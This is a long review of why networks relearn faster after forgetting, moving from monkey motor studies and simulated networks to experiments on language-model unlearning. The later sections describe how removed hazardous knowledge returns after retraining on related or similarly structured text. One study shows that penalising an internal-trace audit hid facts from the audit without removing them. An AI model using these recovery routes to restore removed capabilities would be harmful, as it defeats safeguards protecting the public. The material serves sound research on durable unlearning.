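Real networks aren't linear in their weights, so earlier training can change their features and therefore *K*. A network with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows this. Its output is *a* × *b*, its target is 1, and its *K* is *a*² + *b*². We can think of *b* as stored content and *a* as a gate that controls how much of it reaches the output.

| Network | *a* | *b* | Output | *K* | Gain in output from one step (η = 0.1) |
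|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Trained, then unlearned through both weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Trained, then unlearned through the gate only | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.099 |

All three networks have the same output, but the one with a closed gate starts relearning about 50 times as fast as the others. Unlearning that changes both weights retraces the original training and returns the network to its untrained state. Unlearning that changes only some layers of a language model might act more like closing the gate. Closing the gate resembles Heald's apparent learning, in which a memory stays intact while its use changes.

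The changed features might help a model learn any fact about the subject, new or old, even if they don't contain the lost facts. This possibility is closer to Herzfeld's theory, in which earlier errors make people learn faster without preserving the correction.

Relearning may also be fast because the outputs never matched. Softmax, the function that turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities, can turn very different scores into probabilities close to zero. If one model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 100 and another gives it 1 in 10,000, both will almost always fail a question-and-answer test. In a simple case with two possible answers, where each training step can raise the right answer's score by at most 0.1, the first model reaches a probability of one half in about 56 steps and the second in about 102.

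An experimenter who matched the models by accuracy would report large savings, even though both had the same fixed features. With a softmax output, the models still relearn identically if their raw scores are linear in the weights and they assign the same probability to every possible answer. Matching only the probability of the right answer isn't enough when there are several wrong ones, because the models can divide the remaining probability differently among them.

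The optimiser can also carry over running averages from earlier training, so a model that keeps them may take different first steps from one that doesn't. Herzfeld and colleagues compare their rule to an optimiser called RPROP, which takes larger steps for a weight while its gradient keeps the same sign, and so would have a crude memory of errors. Starting both models with a fresh optimiser removes this difference. In the linear case, they then relearn identically even under an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, because the same residuals always produce the same gradients.

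Faster relearning is therefore good evidence that earlier training changed the network's features, provided that the starting points are properly matched, the optimiser is fresh, and the same data is presented in the same order.

### When relearning some items restores others

According to *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, when people who had learned and partly forgotten the letter positions on an unusual keyboard relearned some of them, their memory for the rest also improved. Stone and Jupp proved in *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) that the same effect occurs in linear networks that spread each association across all their weights. They call this effect free-lunch learning and distinguish it from ordinary generalisation.

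Relearning some items also improves others because forgetting has moved weights that all the items share, and relearning moves those weights part of the way back. For two items whose features have the same total strength, the size of the effect depends on *c*, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of features, which is 0 when they don't overlap and 1 when they are identical. If the weights drifted at random, fully relearning one item reduces the average squared error on the other by a fraction *c*². With *c* = 0.5, that error falls by a quarter.

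Stone and Jupp (2008) proved in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* that the effect reverses if the weights shrink towards zero instead of drifting randomly, so that relearning some associations makes performance on the others worse. After uniform shrinkage, relearning one set of associations adds back a fraction of what an untrained network would learn from that set alone. If the other set is unrelated, this addition only disturbs the outputs on it.

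Neither result applies directly to unlearning, which pushes the weights in a chosen direction instead of letting them drift or shrink. Even with random drift, the free lunch would be negligible in a large model. If the items' features are unrelated, relearning *k* items in a linear network with *d* weights removes on average a fraction *k*/*d* of the squared error on the others. With a thousand relearned facts and a billion weights, that fraction is one in a million.

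A large recovery of facts left out of retraining would therefore need a different explanation. If unlearning moved the weights mainly along one direction shared by all the facts, such as one that makes the model generally more likely to refuse questions on the subject, retraining on a few facts could reverse most of that change. The other facts would then return too, because unlearning had not removed them individually.

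A control model that was never trained on the facts is still necessary, because training on a few facts may improve any model's performance on the others. With fixed features, two models that match on the retrained items change their weights by exactly the same amount, so their outputs on the items left out of retraining also shift equally. If the models also matched on those left-out items before relearning, a larger gain on them in the model originally trained on them would again suggest that its features had changed.

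## Brain recordings and small simulated networks: the traces left after washout

When a learner relearns faster from a matched start, something inside it must have changed, but behaviour alone can't show what. Neuroscientists have looked for the change in monkeys' brains. Other researchers have looked for it in small artificial networks, where they can also alter it and see whether relearning slows.

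### Activity that doesn't go back

A monkey's reaching can return to normal while its brain activity stays different, because many patterns of activity produce the same movement. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two neurons' firing rates. If one neuron fires five more spikes a second and the other fires five fewer, the movement stays the same. Researchers call this kind of change in activity output-null. With hundreds of neurons, many such changes are possible, so a memory could persist in them without disturbing ordinary movement.

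Sun, O'Shea and colleagues (2022) found such a trace in *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*. They trained two monkeys to wait for a signal before reaching to one of 12 targets, and recorded activity in the motor and premotor cortex, two brain regions that prepare and direct movement. A robotic handle then applied a force field to reaches towards only one of the targets.

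As the monkeys learned, their neural activity during the wait changed in two ways. The part that predicted the force they were about to apply changed only for the trained target and its neighbours. The other change, which Sun and colleagues call a uniform shift, was the same for all 12 targets, including distant ones where the monkeys' reaches hadn't changed.

The monkeys then made hundreds of washout reaches with the field off. Their movements and the activity that predicted force returned to normal, but most of the uniform shift remained. Washout also added a second shift in a direction nearly unrelated to the first, so it didn't simply reverse the learning.

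The direction of the shift depended on what the monkeys had learned. Opposite fields at the same target shifted activity in nearly opposite directions, while fields at targets 90° apart produced shifts nearly at right angles. When the monkeys learned opposite fields at targets 30° apart, the two shifts partly opposed each other, and learning either field took more than 400 trials, compared with fewer than 200 when they learned one alone. Random pushes, which the monkeys couldn't learn to predict, produced no shift.

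Learning a cursor rotation didn't produce the uniform shift either. Much of the human evidence on savings comes from rotations, so the shift can't be a general explanation for savings.

In *Learning leaves a memory trace in motor cortex*, Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found a different trace using a brain-computer interface, which turns recorded brain activity directly into cursor movement. The researchers chose the rule that converts activity into movement, so they could calculate what any pattern of activity would have done under a different rule. In ordinary reaching, nobody knows exactly how each neuron affects the hand.

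Three monkeys steered the cursor with a familiar rule, learned a new one, and then went back to the familiar one. The researchers calculated that, on average, brain activity from this last stage would have steered the cursor better under the new rule than activity from before the monkeys learned it. The improvement appeared for 218 of 344 targets (eight in each of 43 sessions). It was larger where the monkeys had learned more. One monkey, which generally learned less than the other two, showed no reliable trace.

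The trace was at least as strong for targets the monkeys now reached faster than before, and it lay mostly in activity that had no effect on the cursor under the familiar rule. It was therefore not a sign that the monkeys had failed to readjust.

### Why recordings can't show the cause

Sun's monkeys relearned the force field faster when it returned in the same session. Across five sessions, they also needed fewer trials when their neural activity had a shorter distance to move along the uniform shift. We would expect this if the leftover shift gave them a head start.

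But the memory could be in the cerebellum, which researchers link closely to implicit adaptation, and the shift in motor cortex could be a side effect of signals from there. Losey and colleagues didn't test relearning. They suggest that their trace could let a monkey start from a better position, which would be retention, and they say their results don't address whether the monkey would also learn faster.

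Showing that a trace causes savings requires changing only the trace and then measuring relearning. Interventions in monkeys are much less precise. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* (2025) describes an experiment that blocked the cerebellum's output while monkeys adapted to a force field. Activity in motor cortex before a reach then differed more between trials with and without the field. This supports the idea that activity in motor cortex depends partly on another region, but blocking a whole pathway changes far more than one pattern of activity.

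### Relearning in early neural networks

Artificial networks are much easier to manipulate than brains, and researchers have studied relearning in them since the 1980s. In Hinton and Plaut's *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), each connection has one weight that changes slowly and lasts and another that changes quickly and fades. Smith and colleagues later proposed a similar pair of processes for people. Once new learning had degraded a set of old associations, retraining the network on some of them also improved the others. Stone and Jupp later analysed this effect as free-lunch learning.

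Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied Ebbinghaus's savings measure to neural networks. At the time, researchers worried that networks lost almost all old material when they learned something new. By the savings measure, a network that failed a test on the old material but relearned it quickly had forgotten less than its test score suggested.

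*Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1993) describes several research groups using relearning time in this way. It also describes Hetherington's method for reducing forgetting, which was to first train a network on many similar items. A network trained like that would probably learn any new item of the same type quickly, so its relearning time alone can't show that particular items survived. Showing that would require a control network with the same initial training that had never seen those items.

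### A simulated arm in a force field

In *A context-free model of savings in motor learning*, Shahbazi, Codol and colleagues (2026) trained 40 recurrent networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The units in a recurrent network feed back into one another, so activity carries over from one moment to the next. Each network had 128 units and received the target's position, a signal to go, and slightly delayed feedback about the hand and muscles.

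The networks first learned to reach anywhere within the arm's range. The researchers then fixed the connections into and out of the recurrent units, so that all later learning had to change the connections between those units. Training continued in four phases, in batches of 32 simulated trials:

| Phase | Force field | Batches |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Off | 10,000 |
| First learning | On | 3,200 |
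| Washout | Off | 10,000 |
| Relearning | On | 3,200 |

The networks received no input indicating whether the field was on. By the end of washout, their hand paths differed from baseline by only 0.1 mm on a 10 cm reach.

When the field came back, the networks' initial reaches bent less than in the first round, and their errors then shrank faster. Shahbazi and colleagues count both results as savings, but the smaller initial error is retention, and it means the two rounds started from different levels of error. The researchers estimated learning speed by fitting a curve with separate terms for the initial error and the rate of improvement. This accounts for the head start only if the networks' learning follows that curve.

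The first error was smaller even though the weights were the same as at the end of washout, when the networks were reaching normally. The field exerts no force until the arm moves, so the networks couldn't have prepared for it. The advantage must have come from how they responded to feedback once the field began to push the arm off course. Ordinary reaching didn't require this response, so testing the networks on ordinary reaches couldn't reveal that they had kept it.

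Larger networks were also more likely to show savings. About 80% of networks with 256 units did, whether the researchers looked at the first error or the learning rate. With fewer than 32 units, the proportion could fall almost to chance. Shahbazi and colleagues suggest that a larger network has room to keep some of the old learning where it doesn't interfere with ordinary reaching. These percentages count networks with any savings, however slight, so they don't show that larger networks saved more training. One reviewer thought the overall effect looked fairly small.

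As a control, the researchers trained networks on the opposite field, washed it out, and then introduced the original field. These networks showed no savings, and their first errors were larger than those of networks with no earlier field training. The advantage in the main experiment therefore depended on having learned the same field before.

Leow's and Herzfeld's participants learned a rotation faster if they had already experienced its errors when the opposite rotation ended. The networks made similar errors during washout but, unlike people, did not learn faster as a result. Shahbazi and colleagues suggest that familiar errors may reactivate the earlier learning, as in those human studies, but their control makes it unlikely that the errors alone are enough.

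### Changing the trace directly

Like Sun's monkeys, the networks showed a uniform shift in their activity before each reach, and part of the shift remained after washout. Shahbazi and colleagues could then change activity along the direction of that shift alone and observe the effect, which nobody can yet do in an animal.

At the start of the second round, before any relearning, they pushed the network's activity further along the shift or back the other way for a single 10-millisecond step during the wait before the reach. Pushing it further made the hand's path through the force field straighter, while pushing it back made the path bend more. A large enough push back removed the advantage over the first exposure entirely. The pushes had little effect on muscle commands before the reach began.

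This is stronger evidence than a correlation in recordings, because it shows that activity in this direction affects how well the network compensates for the field. But the researchers measured only the first error, so they tested what causes retention, not what causes faster learning. They also moved activity by whole multiples of the original shift, which was probably more than remained after washout.

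In a stricter test, researchers would remove only the part left after washout and then let the network relearn. They would also shift networks that had never been exposed to the field in the direction of that leftover part. If those networks improved as much, that direction would help any network resist the field, even one that had never learned it.

It is also unclear how much the result depends on the training method. Another reviewer asked whether savings would appear under a different learning rule, and the researchers left this for future work. *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases* (Vafidis and Rangel, 2024) reports faster relearning in a simulated network whose connections change using only locally available information. But that network also learns faster when outcomes are unexpected, so its savings could have a different cause.

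### The objection from human experiments

The reviewer who called the effect small also raised a more basic problem, which is that the networks have no conscious strategy and so should resemble human implicit adaptation, which several studies have found to be weaker the second time. The reviewer, who has worked on this weakening, cited Avraham and Ivry's evidence that experience during washout causes it, and asked whether very small networks might show it too.

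Shahbazi and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether savings could arise from a purely implicit process, with no strategy or contextual cues, and weren't trying to model everything that happens when a person relearns. They suggest that in people, interference or the interaction between strategy and implicit adaptation could hide the capacity for implicit savings. They think washout erases what the small networks learned.

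The reply is reasonable, since a simulation can show that something is possible without showing that it happens in people. But strategy can't easily explain the weakening that Avraham and Ivry found with false feedback. Ordinary reaches were enough to cause it, and the networks made many of them.

The design of the simulation may explain some of the disagreement, although this is an inference from comparing the two sets of experiments. The networks trained on 10,000 batches of ordinary reaches before their first exposure to the field and another 10,000 before their second. Avraham and Ivry's participants had much less ordinary practice before the first round than before the second. If ordinary reaching also makes networks slower to adapt, it would have slowed both rounds in the simulation, and comparing the rounds wouldn't reveal the effect. Introducing the field to some networks after only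 a little ordinary practice would test this.

### A memory without a visible trace

In *Neural signatures of motor memories emerge in neural network models*, Chang and colleagues simulated Losey's cursor task in recurrent networks of 400 units. Both the uniform shift and Losey's memory trace appeared after ordinary gradient descent, without any special mechanism to protect old memories. The memory trace disappeared when the researchers reset the weights to their values from before the new rule.

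Networks with larger memory traces did better when the new rule first returned, while the size of the uniform shift was unrelated to how well they did. The first relationship is almost built into the measurements, because the memory trace is a calculation of how well activity under the familiar rule would work under the new one, and the network's first attempt after the new rule returns tests nearly the same thing. That first attempt also measures retention, not relearning speed. Chang and colleagues chose not to compare relearning speeds because the networks would have started with different errors, a problem that a matched start avoids.

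The networks then received an extra input that indicated which rule was in force. When this cue was strong, the uniform shift vanished as soon as the networks went back to the familiar rule, and the memory trace shrank. The networks also learned less of the new rule when the cue was strong, but they forgot almost nothing of what they had learned. Finding no trace in a network's ordinary activity therefore doesn't show that the network has forgotten the new rule.

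A trace also doesn't necessarily show where learning took place. In another version, only a second, upstream network learned, and it passed its output to the first. Both kinds of trace still appeared in the first network.

The paper's reviewers pointed out that the simulated task closely matches Losey's but not Sun's, which could be why the uniform shift didn't predict performance. They also asked for experiments that manipulate the traces, since the links between the traces and behaviour were only correlations. Chang and colleagues said they planned to run such experiments.

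### Relearning a lost language

The speech networks in *Lost but not erased* are much larger, with about 109 million weights, and the experiment measures relearning speed directly. Plantinga and colleagues were interested in children adopted abroad, who can lose their first language completely but later relearn its sounds faster than other people learn them. In one version of the experiment, they trained networks to transcribe German and then switched them abruptly to French.

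After 4,000 updates on French, the networks' accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word had fallen to 25.9%. Their accuracy was 25.4% when scrambled input replaced the real speech, so they were getting almost no information from the German audio and were predicting from the preceding text. The researchers continued training on French well beyond this point before reintroducing German.

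The networks then reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps (95% interval 12.3% to 16.2%) than networks that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had learned English and then French. The second comparison matters because a first language can help with any later one. The networks that began with German reached 80% accuracy in French in 30% fewer steps than beginners. Counting steps to a fixed score doesn't correct for a head start, but so little German was left after the switch that any head start was probably small.

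To find the source of the advantage, the researchers swapped groups of layers between the networks that had once known German and those that never had. Swapping the lowest four layers, which process sound before the network has clearly separated it into vowels and consonants, reduced the advantage most. The researchers had to retrain parts of the swapped layers briefly on French to make them fit their new networks, so the swap was not the only change. This is still better evidence about what causes *faster* relearning than the simulated arm provides, because the researchers altered the network and then measured how quickly it learned.

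They also varied how long the networks trained on the first language, and compared their internal activity with that of networks trained only on that language. The leftover similarity roughly doubled as first-language training increased from 3,400 to 5,000 updates, stayed near its peak until about 6,700, and had begun to decline by 8,400. Three of the four language pairs followed this pattern, but in networks trained on English and then French, the similarity kept growing with more English training.

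More training on the first language therefore doesn't always leave a larger trace. The researchers didn't test whether it leads to more savings, because their relearning experiment used only networks with 8,400 updates of first-language training. Some of the similarity also reflected features that related languages share. When the researchers tested networks on German, those that had started with English showed a trace only slightly smaller than the trace in those that had learned German.

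### Two predictions for language models

Both of these predictions are inferences. None of the studies tested a language model that had unlearned something.

If larger networks have more room to change their behaviour without overwriting earlier learning, larger language models should show more savings after unlearning. Unlearning would then become less secure as models grow, but it would also be easier to restore refusals that someone had removed.

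The evidence for this is thin. It comes from networks with at most a few hundred units, and it covers how often savings appeared, not how large they were. The effect may also depend on spare capacity rather than size. A language model has billions of weights but has also learned a great deal, so it's hard to say how much capacity remains. A test of the prediction would need a control model at every size that had never been exposed to the material, since larger models may learn new material faster anyway.

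The second prediction is that a limited group of layers should account for much of the relearning advantage. The speech experiment doesn't show which layers those would be in a language model, because the speech model's lowest layers handle sound, and facts about the world may depend on quite different ones. Because of Chang's result with the upstream network, researchers would need to swap the layers' weights, as Plantinga did, and not just look for unusual activity.

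Swapping layers may be easier in language models than in the speech networks, because models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights should have compatible layers. It could also show whether unlearning suppressed the facts or left only features that help with relearning. Suppose a researcher replaces a few layers of a model that has unlearned the facts with the corresponding layers from a model that never learned them. If relearning becomes slower, the replaced layers contained something that had been speeding it up. If the facts come back immediately, the remaining layers must have held them while the replaced layers blocked them.

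## Relearning experiments on language models that have forgotten or unlearned facts

The clearest evidence that a language model relearns individual facts faster comes from ordinary forgetting, in which training on other material degrades what the model knew. Experiments on deliberate unlearning mostly test whether the facts come back at all. Few include a comparison model that was never trained on the material, and fewer still start both models at the same level of performance.

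### Invented facts in a small model

The savings test by Zhou described earlier used 576 invented facts and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with about 1.5 billion weights. Besides the taught and control histories, it included a third in which the model learned a wrong answer:

| Training history | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Taught | Myrorak's element is zoridium |
| Control | Myrorak has a certain registry code, and zoridium is the element of something else |
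| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium |

Zhou rotated the facts through the histories so that easy ones couldn't be concentrated in one group. All the copies then trained on the same stream of new facts, with no review of the old ones. After 100 steps, Zhou retrained the copies on 192 of the original facts, one at a time.

Each fact had eight possible answers, and Zhou measured the log odds of the right answer against the other seven, in nats. Averaged over several points in the first 16 relearning steps, taught facts gained 0.177 nats more than control facts, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 1.19. The advantage appeared in all three repeats (0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats).

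Facts with a wrong answer gained no more than control facts (a difference of −0.002 nats), so practice at answering questions about Myrorak's element doesn't seem to explain the savings. The facts with a wrong answer also took slightly more steps to learn than control facts in every repeat. Anterograde interference would have that effect, but in two of the three repeats the results were compatible with no difference.

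The saving of 0.69 steps is the difference between taught and control facts, but the 18% figure divides it by the 3.7 to 4.0 steps the model needed for a separate set of new facts. Zhou tested the model only after 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps and estimated the values in between, so a saving of less than one step is approximate. The advantage had almost vanished by step 16.

A bigger limitation is that the model had only partly forgotten the facts. When relearning began, the odds of the right answer were still about 1.5 times as high for taught facts as for control facts, a head start larger than the savings. The savings stayed positive after statistical adjustments for this, but those adjustments may extrapolate to a matched start that the experiment didn't reach. Zhou tried to force a matched start by overwriting the facts with wrong answers at a high learning rate. That closed most of the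 gap but broke the model, so Zhou discarded the result.

Savings stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 nats whether relearning began 50 or 250 steps into the new material, although the head start shrank and then grew back over that period. How well the model still answered therefore poorly predicted how fast it would relearn. Hadjiosif's experiments on people found a similar separation between lasting memory and faster relearning.

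These results all come from one small model. A model may also store invented facts differently from facts that appeared many times in its pretraining data.

### Facts that return without being retaught

Relearning time is hard to interpret for real facts, because there is usually no copy of the model that never learned them to compare with. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by having a model unlearn a set of facts, retraining it on four fifths of them, and testing it only on the rest. They chose facts such as the years of unrelated events, so that learning some would give little help in guessing the others. They count a fact as lost only if the model's weights would be the same had the answer been different.

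They worked mainly with a version of Llama 3 that has 8 billion weights, and compared three ways of unlearning:

- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with ordinary training on other text, which keeps the model working.
- RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted text.
- The third method trains the model on incorrect answers.

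The researchers retrained each model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. For facts from pretraining, models unlearned with any of the methods recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

The 88% figure slightly overstates recovery because the tests were multiple choice. If the original model scored 75% on questions with four options, random guessing would count as 33% recovery. But 88% recovery would mean a score of 66%, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

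This result shows that the weights still held the information and that training on other facts could make it accessible. It is not savings, because nobody retaught the tested facts, or retention, because accuracy was low until retraining began.

The result also counts against the prediction from motor interference that teaching competing answers makes facts hardest to recover. Training on incorrect answers made the facts no harder to recover than the other methods did. However, this method taught several wrong answers to each question instead of the same one each time, and it lowered accuracy less than the others before relearning.

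Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on random birthdays, which they had first taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that unlearning may look more robust in experiments on facts taught this way than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

Some models can still recall supposedly unlearned facts before any retraining. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) counted a fact as forgotten only if a model failed on all 15 paraphrases of a question, both alone and after a few other questions with their answers. This stricter test of forgetting raised measured accuracy after unlearning by as much as 43 percentage points compared with asking each question once. The weights were the same in both tests, so the model had retained facts that the simpler test missed. Researchers who used the simpler test in a relearning experiment could mistake this retention for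 savings.

### How related the new data has to be

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that retraining can restore unlearned material without including any of it. After training on public medical articles, one model again produced information about biological weapons that it had supposedly unlearned. Another reproduced passages it had memorised after training on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter.

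A later benchmark by the same research group, called BLUR, compared different kinds of text. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) retrained unlearned models on loosely related text, on text about a more distant subject, or on Lorem Ipsum, the meaningless filler that designers use in page layouts. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how much of the original model's wording it reproduced. These are the results after unlearning by gradient ascent:

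| Unlearned subject | Before retraining | Loosely related text | More distant text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 (magic in general) | 0.29 |
| Hazardous biology and chemistry | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 (college biology) | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 (car brands) | 0.16 |

The results support only part of the benchmark's stated conclusion that all the texts helped and that closer ones generally helped more. Filler lowered the scores for famous people under all three unlearning methods tested. Text about car brands restored almost as much knowledge of famous people as text about films and celebrities did.

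The scoring also makes small gains hard to interpret, because it rewards shared words in the same order. Singh and colleagues show that "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83 against the correct sentence about Paris, while "Of France, Paris is the capital" scores 0.17. In BLUR, the models that had unlearned hazardous science by gradient ascent produced barely coherent text, so some of their improvement after training on filler text may have come from producing normal sentences again. The comparison had no control model that had never been trained on the hazardous science, which could have revealed this.

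*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that new text restores unlearned facts mainly when its sentences have the same structure as the text used for unlearning, and that sharing a topic matters much less. Varying the sentence structure of the unlearning data reduced this recovery and made forgetting faster.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues fits that explanation, although they weren't testing it. They made models unlearn 100 questions and answers about history, then trained them on 200 general-knowledge questions that had the same form but covered mostly unrelated subjects, such as geography and sport. In models that had unlearned through gradient difference, this training raised accuracy on the unlearned questions from 2% to 51%, compared with 76% in the original model. In models that had unlearned through RMU, accuracy rose only from 12% to 14%.

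The disagreement is partly about what "unrelated" means. Data on a different subject can restore a lot of the unlearned knowledge if it reverses a change that unlearning applied to a whole type of question, as the linear theory suggested. There is little good evidence that meaningless text restores facts.

### Matching a model that never learned

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report the closest thing to a strict test of savings after deliberate removal. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and another model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both Korean and English text, until the two gave almost identical probabilities.

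Both models then trained on Korean for 500 steps, and the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same thing happened with models that had lost multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction. Both results held at every learning rate tested.

These are savings, measured against a never-exposed control that started from nearly the same point. Matching the models' probabilities as well as their test scores makes a hidden head start much less likely than matching accuracy alone. According to the linear theory, the earlier training must then have changed the network's features.

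It's less clear what those features contained. Korean is a capability rather than a list of facts, and the model might have learned any language faster after training on two. Unlike the speech-network experiment, Lee's didn't compare the model with others that had started with a different language.

Lee and colleagues also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so copying the outputs had given it the behaviour but no advantage in relearning.

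This suggested a remedy: have a model unlearn something, then train a fresh model to copy that model. This kind of copying is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The researchers tried the remedy after three unlearning methods. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they copied, and sometimes about as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

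The remedy's effectiveness depends on how well the first step worked. It was least effective for arithmetic after RMU, which had left accuracy at 6.8% on the unwanted problems and reduced it to 62% on the wanted ones. The best method left accuracy at 1.3% on the unwanted problems and 80% on the wanted ones.

Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights before repairing them:

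damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

When α is 0, the model keeps all its old weights. When α and β are both 1, it starts from scratch. UNDO then repairs the damaged model by training it to copy the undamaged version. More damage slows relearning, but the repair takes more compute. In its strongest form, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the compute needed for that retraining. It also required people to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

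### Predicting recovery from internal traces

If unlearned facts survive inside a model, developers might be able to detect them before anyone retrains it. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of such facts in 398 publicly released models. Eight different methods had been used to make these models unlearn facts about fictional authors.

The researchers asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without containing the answer. When a model didn't name the author, they took its activations from the middle and later layers and estimated which words those activations favoured by approximating the effect of the remaining layers. If part of the author's name was among the top ten words, they counted the author as internally accessible. They scaled the scores so that 0 meant the same access as in a model never trained on those authors and 1 meant the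 same access as in the original model.

The score was above the never-trained level in 85% of the models, and significantly above it in 73%. The median was 0.69, but it varied widely by unlearning method. One way of training models to answer "I don't know" left a median of 1.00, as if no unlearning had happened inside the model. NPO (negative preference optimisation), which trains a model to treat the right answers as rejected ones, left a median of 0.00.

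Internal access doesn't measure performance, so by itself it doesn't show retention or savings. To find out whether it predicted recovery, Song and colleagues retrained a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They retrained the never-trained model in the same way and subtracted its gains, to remove improvement that any model would have shown.

Models with more internal access recovered more (a correlation of 0.35) and took fewer steps (−0.70). The correlation with recovery was still 0.33 after the researchers controlled for each model's results on ordinary tests. However, it was only 0.18 among models that had passed the test of forgetting. The audit would be most useful for these models, because developers would be most likely to release them. The step counts also include any head start from retained knowledge, so they don't measure learning speed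 alone.

The audit couldn't identify which facts would return, scoring 0.504 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that many facts share, and that retraining on a few facts reopens it for the others. That would also explain Deeb and Roger's results.

Using the audit as a training target, by adding a penalty for internal access, lowered the audit score from 0.67 to 0.55 but raised the share of tested facts that came back from 28% to 39%. A separate test, which transfers internal activity between models to see whether it carries the facts, showed almost no change in how deeply they had been removed, so the penalty had hidden the traces from the audit without removing the facts.

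That separate test was more informative when nobody trained against it. Among models unlearned by gradient difference, those with deep removal recovered 2.5% of the tested facts, while those with shallow removal recovered 80%. The same method can evidently produce very different results depending on its settings, so knowing only which method was used is little help in predicting how durable the unlearning will be. Deeb and Roger's warning also applies, since the models had learned about these authors through fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining might be harder to remove.

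### Resistance, damage and a possible exception

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has damaged it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1, each altered by a different method for removing hazardous knowledge. They also measured how much unlearning had changed the gradients on hazardous text, closely related harmless text and ordinary text.

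| Where unlearning had changed the model | Number of methods | Accuracy regained on the unlearned questions |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nowhere | 3 | −0.2 to 0.6 percentage points |
| Mainly on hazardous and closely related text | 5 | 5.9 to 30.2 percentage points |
| On ordinary text as well | 3 | 0 to 1.2 percentage points |

Regained accuracy alone is a misleading measure here because it makes six of these methods look highly robust. Three of them had barely removed anything, so there was almost nothing to regain. The other three had reduced the models to guessing on the hazardous questions and also badly damaged their general ability.

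These figures measure how much the models recovered after a fixed amount of retraining. They don't measure savings, which would require comparing the speed of relearning with the speed of first-time learning. A relearning test also needs a separate check that the model still works. Some RMU models in Song's study recovered nothing, but the comparison gives no score for their general ability, so damage may explain that result.

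Singh and colleagues report a method, JensUn, that seems to resist recovery without such damage. It trains a model to answer "No idea" to the unwanted questions while keeping its other outputs close to the original model's. Both objectives use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this measure has an upper limit, so long training is less likely to push the model's outputs to extremes.

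JensUn also starts gently. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to the next word of "No idea". The total size of the initial push on the model's raw scores is

- 2(1 − *q*) with the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence
- *q*(1 − *q*) log((1 + *q*)/*q*) with the Jensen–Shannon divergence

Before unlearning, *q* is close to zero, so the Kullback–Leibler push is close to its maximum of 2, while the Jensen–Shannon push is close to zero. Singh and colleagues found that the large early push damaged the model's general answers, which never fully recovered.

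Unlearning with JensUn reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion weights from 76% to 0% on the same 100 history questions, which covered five topics. An automated judge still rated the model's answers to general questions almost as highly as the original model's.

The researchers then retrained the model on two of the five topics and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If those topics were typical, the original model would have answered about 46 correctly. Retraining on half the questions about a single topic recovered only 1 of the other 10 answers.

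This result is evidence against the view that unlearned facts always come back easily. It is hard to compare with Deeb and Roger's 88%, though, because they retrained on 628 facts, while Singh and colleagues retrained on about 40. Singh and colleagues also ran this test only on JensUn, so it doesn't show how other methods would have done under the same conditions.

For JensUn, the number of unlearning steps also mattered. After 200 steps, training on related history questions brought accuracy back to 23%, but after 400 steps it brought accuracy back to only 3%. The motor results had suggested that extra competing training would add little, and doubling the steps did make little difference for the three other unlearning methods in this comparison.

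The experiments on JensUn models so far test only whether other data can bring the removed facts back. Nobody has yet retaught a JensUn model the facts themselves and compared its speed with that of a model that never knew them, so it might still show large savings.

### Never learning the material

Developers can also keep unwanted material out of pretraining. A model trained this way has nothing to unlearn, and adding the knowledge later takes as much training as learning it for the first time.

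Teaching a model knowledge that was filtered out of its pretraining data can take a lot of fine-tuning. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning intended to teach them that knowledge. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

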